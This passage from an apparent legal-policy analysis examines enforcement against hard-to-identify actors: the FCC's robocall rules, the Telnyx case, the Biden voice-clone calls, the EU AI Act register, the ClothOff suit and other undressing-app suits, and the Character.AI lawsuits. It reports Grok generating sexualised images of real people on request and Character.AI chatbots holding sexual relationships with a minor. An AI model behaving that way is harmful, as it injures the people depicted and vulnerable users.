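None of these three sets of proposals appears to have become a rule by the end of November 2026. The FCC's April proposal, *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register in May as a proposed rule, and 49 attorneys general were still sending suggestions for the database in November. That month the FCC did adopt a requirement that companies that carry calls over the internet obtain new national-security certifications before they can get American phone numbers directly, according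 to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reported that the FCC also voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to numbers.

### Objections from small carriers and on privacy

Small carriers worry about the cost of checking customers who are unlikely to make huge numbers of calls. The FCC asks whether these carriers should face lighter duties, citing a letter from WISPA, a trade association of mostly small internet providers. It also discusses an alternative in which it would publish guidance and protect carriers that followed it from enforcement, and mentions two other industry groups, the VON Coalition and INCOMPAS, in that discussion. Published guidance would give carriers more certainty, but it would also show fraudsters exactly which checks they have to pass.

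The Cloud Communications Alliance wanted the FCC to let carriers rely on customer checks made by another company. The FCC declined for now, because one careless check could then give a bad caller access to the whole network. As a result, an honest business that uses several carriers has to prove its identity to each of them.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the basic checks would apply to everyone who wants a phone line. The FCC itself asks about the risks of collecting and keeping so much personal information, and whether stricter rules for prepaid phones would cut off affordable service. It is considering whether to reject post office boxes and mail-forwarding addresses, which are used by fraudsters but also by people hiding from a violent partner. A person getting a first phone may have no alternative number to give. Limiting the stricter checks to bulk callers would avoid most of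 these problems and still cover the customers who can do the most damage. But it would be hard to define a bulk caller, since a fraudster could divide the calls among many small accounts.

### Telnyx and the meaning of "know your customer"

The main test of the existing duty began on the night of February 6, 2024, when FCC employees and their relatives started receiving calls that purported to come from the agency's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. One recipient was told to pay $1,000 in Google gift cards to avoid jail, according to Ledbetter (2025), in *FCC Proposes Almost $4.5 Million Fine for Illegal Robocall Scheme*. The calls came from two accounts under the name MarioCop at Telnyx, a carrier that sells internet-based calling.

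Telnyx had collected a name, an email address, a physical address and an internet address for the two accounts. It had not checked them, and the names and addresses were fake, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025). The customer paid in Bitcoin, which the FCC mentioned but did not count as a violation. Telnyx blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call and reported them to the FCC. The agency never found out who had opened them.

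In February 2025 the FCC voted 3–1 to propose fining Telnyx $4,492,500, or $2,500 for each of 1,797 calls. The dissenter, Nathan Simington, objected to the FCC's power to fine anyone without a jury and did not defend Telnyx's checks on its customers. The law firm HWG LLP concluded from the FCC's notice that carriers cannot take a customer's details at face value, and that good systems for catching illegal calls quickly will not excuse them.

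Telnyx replied that the FCC had rewritten the rule as strict liability, making a carrier at fault whenever a customer deceives it. The company has a point about fair warning, because the FCC told carriers in 2020 that they could comply in a number of ways and proposed a specific list of checks only after it had accused Telnyx. But the FCC had also told carriers that their measures must actually restrict illegal calling. A carrier that records a false address without checking it doesn't know its customer in any useful sense, and in this case nobody could identify the caller, let alone fine them. A quick response is also a weak defence, since a bulk caller can reach millions of people in 17 hours.

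The case has not settled the argument. Lawyers quoted in Communications Daily's *Settlement Unlikely in Telnyx Robocall NAL* (2025) expected the FCC to pursue the full fine or none, but it had not decided by February 2026, and no decision seems to have followed. The Supreme Court has since upheld the procedure that Telnyx challenged, so the FCC can still finalise the fine.

Telnyx says it has suffered anyway. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Telnyx (2026) said that it lost many customers and that the Industry Traceback Group suspended it for about a year. TCPAWorld's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025) reported that the company also objected to the FCC listing it among "bad actors" in a document about new rules. Telnyx had reason to stress the damage, because it wanted the Court to see the process as unfair. If its account is roughly right, though, an accusation alone can hurt an established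 carrier. That gives such carriers a strong reason to check customers and gives the FCC a good reason to decide its cases faster.

### Registration under the EU AI Act

AI law's closest equivalent to the phone database is the EU's register of high-risk AI systems. The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job or loan applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. A provider generally has to enter itself and any system with one of the sensitive purposes in the register before putting the system on the market. The provider is the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, which can include a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model.

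A non-EU provider of a high-risk system must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents available for ten years and deals with regulators. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must stop representing the provider and alert the authorities. This gives regulators someone they can find, but the Act doesn't make the representative pay the provider's fines.

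Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for systems with sensitive purposes and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Non-EU makers of general-purpose models have needed a representative since August 2025, with an exception for some open-source models.

Even when the register is working, it will miss many of the deployers who are hardest to reach. Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register, although public authorities do. An app that makes fake nude images or a service that clones voices for fraud may fall outside the high-risk categories, and then nobody has to register it.

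The Act does attach some consequences to a missing registration. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the database but isn't. Importers have to check that a foreign provider has appointed a representative. If a provider fails to register, a national regulator can order it to do so and, if it refuses, restrict the system or take it off the market. But the regulator first has to find the provider and then act against it, and cases against hidden or short-lived companies tend to fail at those steps.

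The Act does not require cloud companies, model providers or payment processors to check the register and refuse anyone missing from it. An unregistered hiring tool can therefore keep its API access until a regulator intervenes, whereas a phone carrier without a filing cannot lawfully hand over its calls to other carriers. The EU could copy the American rule by making model providers check the register before they supply a high-risk service, but this would not cover a deployer running an open-weight model on its own computers.

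## The fake Biden call of 2024

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned a magician to make the recording with a commercial voice-cloning tool.

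Nobody could identify the caller in the Telnyx case, but here investigators had Kramer's name within weeks, and he later admitted everything. Even so, he does not appear to have paid anything as of late 2026. The only party known to have agreed to pay is Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put many of the calls on the phone network.

### How Kramer arranged the calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails and interviews. On Friday Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to the magician, an acquaintance in New Orleans who knew AI tools. The magician made two versions with software from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, and sent them back a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

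Kramer set the caller ID to the personal number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. Kramer found the number in a federal election filing and told investigators that he had picked it deliberately.

By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. It used equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life passed calls on to Lingo. Sullivan was at dinner when strangers began calling her to ask to be taken off the list.

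### Finding him and serving him

The Industry Traceback Group traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life. Life answered an FCC subpoena on February 7, seventeen days after the calls, and identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. Kramer had ordered the calls from an established supplier under his own name, so investigators did not have to uncover a false identity. He had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The magician told his story to NBC News on February 23. Kramer took responsibility three days later and said he had wanted to show that AI needed regulation.

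Serving him with court papers took longer than finding him. The League of Women Voters, which encourages voting, sued in March with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. That same day Kramer phoned Sullivan, accused her of being behind the lawsuit and gave her his phone number and email address. According to the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs’ Unassented-to Motion for Entry of Default Against Steve Kramer* (2024), process servers then tried addresses in New York, Florida and Louisiana. Kramer told them by phone that he was in Europe, then that he was in New York and they should "come find me", and in June that he was "not going to get served anything".

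The plaintiffs eventually left the first complaint with Kramer's father in Connecticut. They served an amended one through New Hampshire's secretary of state and mailed a copy, which arrived on July 8, nearly four months after they sued. Kramer was answering his phone throughout this time, and he told a reporter that the lawsuit had no merit. A verified name and address would have added little to what the plaintiffs already knew.

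### The fine, the trial and the lawsuit

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and imposed it in September, eight months after the calls. It set a base of $1,000 a call, doubled that because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm, and applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls it had verified. Kramer acknowledged the proposal by email but never contested it.

Steve Kramer has said he will not pay the FCC's fine, and he doesn't have to unless the Justice Department sues him and wins. The department has until September 2029 to sue but does not seem to have done so. It sometimes brings such cases, and it won a judgment of nearly $10 million against Scott Rhodes, whom the FCC had fined in 2021 for thousands of spoofed calls. The judgment gave the government an enforceable claim, though not necessarily any money. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Combating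 Robocalls and Robotexts* still listed wider powers for the FCC to collect its own penalties as an option for Congress.

New Hampshire indicted Kramer in May 2024 on 26 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he faced decades in prison. He had ignored the civil suit, but he attended his criminal trial and testified, which fits Shavell's view that the threat of prison can influence people whom damages don't. In June 2025, almost 17 months after the calls, the jury acquitted him on all 22 remaining charges.

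New Hampshire had held the primary against the wishes of the Democratic National Committee, so Kramer argued that it was a meaningless straw poll that the voter-suppression law did not cover, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). His lawyers added that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. These arguments would be much weaker if the calls had preceded an ordinary election, so the acquittal doesn't show that criminal law can't apply to such calls.

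The voters won their civil case because Kramer never answered it. A magistrate judge proposed $7,500 for each of the three in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Federal robocall law provided $500 and two state election laws together provided $2,000, and the judge tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. The voters did not have to prove a financial loss. All three had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. The proposed award does not cover Sullivan, who was not a plaintiff.

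The court issued its final order on November 21, 2025, 22 months after the calls. Kramer called the suit a publicity stunt and said he would not pay the $22,500 either (Insurance Journal, 2025). Unlike the FCC's fine, the $22,500 is a debt he already owes, with interest, and the voters can ask a court to help them seize his property. Their lawyers said they would explore further action if he didn't pay, and he doesn't seem to have paid. Finding and seizing his assets could easily use up much of the money.

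The order also permanently bars Kramer from making several kinds of election robocall anywhere in the United States. The magistrate judge rejected a general order to obey the law as too vague and instead listed the forbidden conduct, including automated election calls that attribute statements to someone without their consent. The court can punish a breach as contempt, so the ban has some force even if he never pays. But it came almost two years after the calls, and the court had earlier refused a temporary ban, partly because the request was not specific enough.

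Kramer may well be able to pay something. Prosecutors said he kept homes in several states, his lawyer confirmed that he had more than one residence, and he owns a firm that specialises in getting voters to the polls. No court has found him unable to pay, although one made that finding about John Spiller. Kramer has kept his money so far because neither the government nor the voters have forced him to pay, though they may still do so.

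### The magician and the voice-cloning company

The FCC subpoenaed the magician but does not appear to have fined him. Kramer said the magician had not known how the recording would be used.

Bloomberg reported on January 26, five days after the calls, that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the audio. This was by far the fastest sanction against anyone involved, and it required no court. It still came too late to stop the calls, which began only about 32 hours after the recording was finished. A suspension also barely hinders a user who can open another account or switch tools. If ElevenLabs had verified its customer's identity beforehand, it would have learned the magician's name but not Kramer's.

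No regulator seems to have penalised ElevenLabs. The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, which did not involve the voice software. In February 2024 the agency confirmed that its limits on calls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-generated voices, but those limits apply to the people who make the calls.

### The firms that placed the calls

Voice Broadcasting and Life settled with the League and the voters in May 2025, sixteen months after the calls. The *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) requires no payment, and each side paid its own legal costs. The companies agreed to have clients sign a statement for every number they want to display, and to use software to check that the client using a number is the one that signed for it. An employee must also listen to each recording before the calls go out. If the employee finds a spoofed number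 or a threatening message, the companies must drop the client without a refund, keep the client's name on a list and alert the authorities.

These checks address what Kramer did more directly than any identity check could. The signed statement is the weaker of the two, because the software matches the number to a client's signature without establishing who owns the number. Kramer could have signed for Sullivan's number. The listener would be more likely to catch the call, since a message in the president's voice telling Democrats not to vote is hard to miss. But Voice Broadcasting had already handled this recording and, with Kramer's permission, added the closing sentence that told people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Someone paid to get calls out on time may not stop to question them, so much depends on the training that the settlement also requires.

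### Lingo's customer checks

Lingo completed 3,978 of the calls and signed all of them with an A, the highest grade. Its direct customer was Life, a client of 16 years. Life had certified that it would identify its clients and that it had verified their right to the numbers they used, and Lingo took its word. After the FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024, Lingo told Fortune (2024) that it had followed all federal rules and industry standards.

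Lingo settled that August for $1 million. Its consent decree with the FCC requires it to collect certain details from any business that buys a connection for its own phone system, which is what Life had bought. Kramer could easily have passed most of these checks.

| What Lingo must obtain | Would it have stopped Kramer in January 2024? |
|---|---|
| Legal name, with records to confirm it | No. He used his real name. |
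| Proof less than six months old that the company is in good standing with the state | Probably not, unless his firm had missed a filing or a fee. |
| Federal tax number or business registration number | Probably not. He owned a working firm. |
| Physical address, with records | No. He had several. |
| Evidence of a real business, such as a website or shop | No. "Political consulting" is one of the FCC's own examples of a customer's trade. |
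| Confirmation that no court or agency has ruled against the customer over robocalls | Probably not then, but it should now. |

The table also assumes that Kramer went to Lingo directly. In fact, Lingo would have run these checks on Life, a long-established company that presumably would have passed as well. Lingo must now confirm that carriers sending it calls have contracts forbidding illegal traffic and some way to make their clients follow the rules, but it still doesn't have to learn who those clients are.

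A different term of the settlement would have affected the calls more. Lingo may now give a call an A grade only when it supplied the caller's number, and Sullivan's number came from another carrier. Calls with a lower grade can still go through, though phone companies and their customers have less reason to trust them. When the FCC proposed the fine, one commissioner argued in a published statement that Lingo could have limited the consequences if it had not "rubber stamped" so many calls. This argument is reasonable but limited, because Lingo completed fewer than half of the 9,581 calls.

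The checks would work better against a customer like Telnyx's, who gave a false name and address. They would also help investigators, because a carrier with confirmed records can answer a subpoena quickly. Lingo's obligations expire in August 2027 unless it breaks them.

### Why Lingo settled

Sixteen days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other US carriers they could block all of Lingo's traffic if the company did not act within 48 hours. For a phone company, being blocked was a much greater danger than a $2 million fine. In the settlement, the FCC promised not to use the facts of the case to question whether Lingo was fit to hold its licences.

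Lingo also gave up the protection that Kramer still has by accepting that the $1 million was a debt. It agreed to pay in four instalments over a year, and if it missed one, the whole balance would fall due with interest. The last instalment was due in August 2025, and no default seems to have become public. The money goes to the US Treasury, so none of it compensates the voters or Sullivan.

Lingo differed from the others in that the FCC had a specific rule to enforce against it and could cut it off from the other carriers it needed. Neither Kramer nor ElevenLabs needs an FCC licence, he to advise a campaign or it to sell synthetic speech. Having a business to protect does not by itself explain why Lingo paid, because the others had that too. Voice Broadcasting and Life kept trading and paid nothing under their settlement. Kramer had a consulting firm and decades of political contacts, and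 he has refused to pay anyone.

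## Undressing apps whose owners are hard to find

Undressing apps, also called "nudify" apps, use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude image. Their owners usually hide their names, unlike Steve Kramer, who ordered his robocalls under his own. The websites are easy to find. Traynor, Redmiles and Kohno (2024) studied 20 popular ones, and ISD, a research organisation that works on online harms, counted 181 in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Those 181 sites together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who used two sites may be counted twice.

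A victim who wants to sue a site first has to know which one made the image. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that this is almost impossible to determine. Pennsylvania families sued a private school and several AI companies over images of at least 59 girls but did not name the companies, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

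The apps' users are often much easier to find than their owners, because many are the victims' classmates. Fortune (2024) reported that a Spanish juvenile court had sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation for fake nudes of girls at their school, but the app was still online.

### ClothOff and its alleged owners

In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the owners of ClothOff, an undressing app. She says a classmate used it in 2023, when she was 14, to make a fake nude from an Instagram photo of her at the beach. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports that her lawyer had first sued users of the app. It was hard to learn anything through that suit, because such images of a minor can be a federal crime and people may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them.

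The new suit names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. It also names Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Minsk, Belarus, whom The Guardian had linked to ClothOff.

An earlier complaint, the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), attributes Clothoff.io to a different company, Sol Ecom, Inc., a Florida corporation with its main place of business in a Los Angeles apartment. The city made this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that it believed the allegation but did not yet claim to know it was true. Ownership may have changed between the two complaints, or several companies may have shared the business. But two sets of lawyers and a newspaper had investigated one of the best-known undressing apps without agreeing on who owned it.

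Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle, because it makes them hard to serve and even harder to hold to a judgment. Even finding them was a challenge, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. The plaintiff also named the messaging service Telegram, because it hosted bots that gave access to the app. India Weekly describes Telegram as a nominal defendant, which usually means a party included in a case so that the court's orders can bind it. If nobody from ClothOff appears, the court can still give orders to one large company.

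The plaintiff wants the court to shut ClothOff down and make its owners delete every image. A shutdown could affect more than one site, because she alleges that several other undressing services run on ClothOff's API. If she is right, ClothOff is also an upstream provider. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, later reported that the family was still fighting the case, and no ruling against the owners seems to be public.

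ClothOff told Fox News that it blocks any attempt to make images of minors or of people who have not consented. The San Francisco complaint alleges that Clothoff.io accepted any photo without checking for consent.

### San Francisco's suit against 22 sites

In August 2024, Chiu's office sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited undressing sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). It did not yet know who some of them were, so it named them as "Does", the placeholder American courts allow for unidentified defendants. Investigators then traced the sites through the companies the sites relied on, according to Pena's *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* (2025). By March 2025 the city had named ten defendants and 22 sites.

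Chiu gave Mantzarlis an update in February 2026. Eight of the defendants had received the court papers by then.

| Defendant | Location | Sites in the complaint | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | 2 | Settled |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech Ltd | England | 5 | City expected a default judgment |
| Defirex OÜ | Estonia | 1 | City expected a default judgment |
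| CodeBionic Labs OÜ | Estonia | 1 | City expected a default judgment |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | City still trying to serve the papers |
| Sol Ecom, Inc. | Florida and California | 7 | No outcome reported |
| Three other people | Estonia and Spain | 3 | No outcome reported |

Both defendants who settled were in the United States. The three companies against which the city expected to win default judgments were abroad, but none was in a place known for secrecy. Itai Tech gave a street address in Norwich, and the two Estonian companies shared a registered address and a contact address in Tallinn. A claimant may be able to find out where to send papers from a public company register, but that doesn't force anyone to answer them.

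Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, and a court approved the agreement in May 2025. The ban also covers the company's owners, so they cannot escape it by forming a new company. This is the suit's clearest success against an operator, and it depended on Briver's consent.

The city had more success with the websites. In June 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) that 10 sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. By February 2026 the number was 11. The complaint links only three sites to the two defendants who settled, so at least eight closed or became inaccessible without a settlement. Some domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and manage web addresses, had agreed to help take sites down. Other owners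 may have chosen to shut their sites or block Californians to avoid trouble.

Some of the 11 sites may still work outside California, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many returned under new names. The complaint lists Clothoff.io, Clothoff.net, Clothoff.org and Clothoff.shop, which suggests that copies are easy to make. The 11 closures are also few compared with the 181 sites that ISD found in August 2026.

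A default judgment could help with the rest. In 2024 a Stanford researcher told Fortune that if the owners never answered, the city might win orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Such orders would be more useful than a fine against Itai Tech, because those companies have reason to obey a California court. Reports of any default judgment since February are hard to find.

### Meta's suit over CrushAI

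Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK Ltd. in Hong Kong in June 2025, accusing the company of advertising its CrushAI undressing apps on Meta's platforms, as Claims Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025) reported. Joy Timeline was registered in Hong Kong, so the case avoided the main difficulty of the ClothOff suit. Meta also asked for much less than the ClothOff suit did, because it sought to stop the advertising and a complete victory would leave the apps running.

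Meta had been removing Joy Timeline's ads for "nudify" apps for months, but the company kept finding ways to place more. Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 'Nudify' App Ads* reports that Meta alleges more than 87,000 ads, at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages. Indicator had separately found dozens of web domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. The ads often showed no nudity, or only a few frames in a longer video, so software that screened for sexual images missed many of them.

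Meta was in a stronger position than the phone carriers because it sold the advertising itself and could refuse any customer without a court's permission. But it had difficulty recognising the same customer under a new name. If Meta had verified the company behind every advertiser account, it might have connected many of those 170 accounts, unless Joy Timeline had found other people to open them.

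When it sued, Meta also announced software designed to recognise ads for undressing apps even when the ads contain no nudity, and said it would share information about the advertisers with other technology companies. The day before the announcement, Indicator found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other undressing services, which Meta removed when Indicator reported them. Such ads continued after the announcement. Indicator later found at least 9,156 ads for 11 undressing tools that Meta had run since September 10, 2025, though these were not necessarily Joy Timeline's. No result of the Hong Kong suit seems to be public.

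### Pressure on the other suppliers

Undressing sites need web hosting, a way for users to log in and a way to collect money. They do not need the continued cooperation of a model provider, because many run altered versions of open-weight image models. The other services often come from large companies that are easy to find. Indicator examined a sample of 85 sites, partly by inspecting their source code, and found that:

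- Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery (which speeds up a site by storing copies of it in many places) for 62 of them, or 73%.
- Google's sign-in service worked on 53 of them, or 62%.
- Some accepted card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

These suppliers differ in how much they can hurt a site by leaving. A site that loses Google's sign-in button can ask for an email address and password instead. Losing card payments probably hurts more, since fewer customers have cryptocurrency than cards. But a payment company that deals with an intermediary may not know which site is collecting the money. Lingo had the same problem with Kramer's calls, because it knew Life Corporation but not Life's clients.

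*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies in August 2025 to demand action. Indicator reported that ten of the top undressing sites still had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Five of the top ten still used Cloudflare, and six let users log in through Google.

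That period began before San Francisco announced its ten closures, so some of the closed sites' visitors may have moved to sites that stayed open, but the figures cannot show how many did. Demand could also have grown for other reasons, and traffic might have risen faster without the closures. Measuring displacement would require following the users or owners of a closed site, and no published study seems to have done so. ISD's much larger figure for 2026 does not help measure it, because it covers 181 sites and counts visitors rather than visits.

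Apple and Google had removed ClothOff from their app stores, and most social networks had banned it. People could still reach it on the web and through Telegram, because each company that refused it had closed off only one route to the app.

In July 2026, Chiu's office sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its app store and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the letters, the office threatened civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to contact it. The office also noted that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had warned both companies about dozens of such apps in January and April.

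Within days, Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported on July 18 that several were gone. By contrast, 11 months after its March 2025 complaint, the city still had not served Xu.

Removing known apps was easier than finding disguised ones. In October, Apple changed its guidelines to ban apps that are presented as ordinary photo editors but contain an undressing feature. About two weeks later, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Sherman, who campaigns for legal action against the app stores, thinks the new guideline adds almost nothing, since Apple's earlier rules already prohibited these apps. She also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion in revenue from undressing apps. That total includes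 Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what the stores earn from specialised undressing apps.

### Laws on the tools and their suppliers

The main US federal law on these images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish them, or threaten to, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. An undressing site that only gives the image to its user may not count as such a platform or as a publisher. The law therefore does more to limit the spread of images than to stop the services that make them.

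Prosecutors can also seize web addresses. The US Justice Department seized several domains that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 more, which together showed about 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). A seizure doesn't require the owner's cooperation, at least when a company within the court's reach manages the address. However, the seized sites published images, and their owners could register new addresses elsewhere.

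The proposed federal DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make the images. The Senate has passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026). The right to sue would help most when the maker is a known classmate, but would mainly produce another default judgment if the defendant is a British Virgin Islands company that doesn't respond to the lawsuit.

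Minnesota went further and banned the tools themselves, effective August 1, 2026. Companies that let users make the images risk penalties of $500,000 for each violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The size of the penalty does little to deter a shell company that could not pay for even one violation.

California's law is better suited to cases where the operator can't be found. AB 621, enacted in 2025, extends liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making of sexual deepfakes, and lets victims sue them. Chiu relied on these rules in the letters to Apple and Google, and stressed that both companies had been on notice for almost a year. Liability depends on what a supplier knew, so a warning letter has legal value even before anyone sues. Apple and Google may still argue that federal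 law protects them from liability for other people's apps.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act gives the regulator Ofcom more direct powers over suppliers. Ofcom can fine a foreign service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If the service keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can seek a court order requiring payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it, or internet providers and app stores to block access to it. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, one of the companies in San Francisco's suit, £50,000 because its site Undress.cc lacked proper age checks.

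The Act's duties mostly concern illegal content and children's access to pornography, and they do not ban undressing tools themselves. The government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalise creating or supplying such tools. ISD found in August 2026 that 163 of the 181 sites it studied still appeared to be accessible from the UK, so Ofcom's power to have sites blocked had evidently kept few of them out.

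The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is due to apply from December 2, 2026, and fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. EU product-safety rules, which also apply to AI systems, let a national authority require internet companies to restrict access to a website when nothing else would remove a serious risk. This power is more useful than a fine against an operator that never replies. The ban is days old, so nobody can yet tell how often authorities will use that power.

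### Grok, whose owner everyone could find

Around the start of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photos on request. Campaigners estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. This was comparable in scale to the specialised sites, but the company responsible was publicly known. Musk's xAI had made the model and ran the product, so it was both model provider and deployer.

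Governments already knew who ran Grok. Within weeks, regulators in California, the UK and the EU had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked it. Before any court had ruled, X limited image generation to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. X risked losing users, advertisers and access to whole countries, which matters little to a site that can reopen the next day at another address.

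Getting xAI to pay is taking longer. The company now belongs to Musk's SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. In July 2026 more plaintiffs joined a class action against it and Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models. They say people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November. The plaintiffs in these suits still have to establish what the company is liable for, but if they win, they will know whom to collect from.

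A company with money can also afford to challenge the law in court. xAI sued Minnesota in July, arguing that the state's ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is critical of Musk but argues that the company has a good case. The ban counts the inner thigh as an intimate part, and it applies even if the person pictured consented. In September a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. Techdirt objected that this did not address the problem of the law's breadth. The owners of ClothOff are unlikely to make that argument in court, since they would have to identify themselves.

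## AI companies that could not pay: Character.AI and Clearview

Like the owner of Grok, Character.AI and Clearview AI were easy to identify and serve, because both are American companies whose lawyers answered complaints. But neither had enough money to pay what it might owe. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, and Clearview offered the people suing it a share of whatever the company might be worth in the future.

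### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and many users treated the chatbots as friends, therapists or romantic partners. The company behind it, Character Technologies, built its own models and ran the app, so it was both model provider and deployer. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the chatbots. His mother sued that October, and several more families followed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

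The families also sued people and firms with more money. A Texas mother, who brought the second such case, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her defendants included the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she said had knowingly aided the app's development. Both founders had returned to Google in August 2024 under a deal that also gave Google a licence to Character.AI's technology. Harrison Dupré values the deal at $2.7 billion. Press reports at the time said much of the money would buy out shareholders. If so, that money left the company two months before the first family sued. Courts can sometimes reverse payments that leave a company unable to meet its debts, but nobody seems to have shown that these payments did.

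Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had no role in designing or managing the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims against both companies go ahead, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families for undisclosed sums.

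The lawsuits probably affected Character.AI's product while the company still had a business to protect. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though regulators were also pressing it.

State governments had also sued. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the two founders alongside the company, while the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) names only the company. A complaint "in equity" asks a court to order or forbid something, so it can be useful even against a defendant with no money.

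### The bankruptcy and the halt on lawsuits

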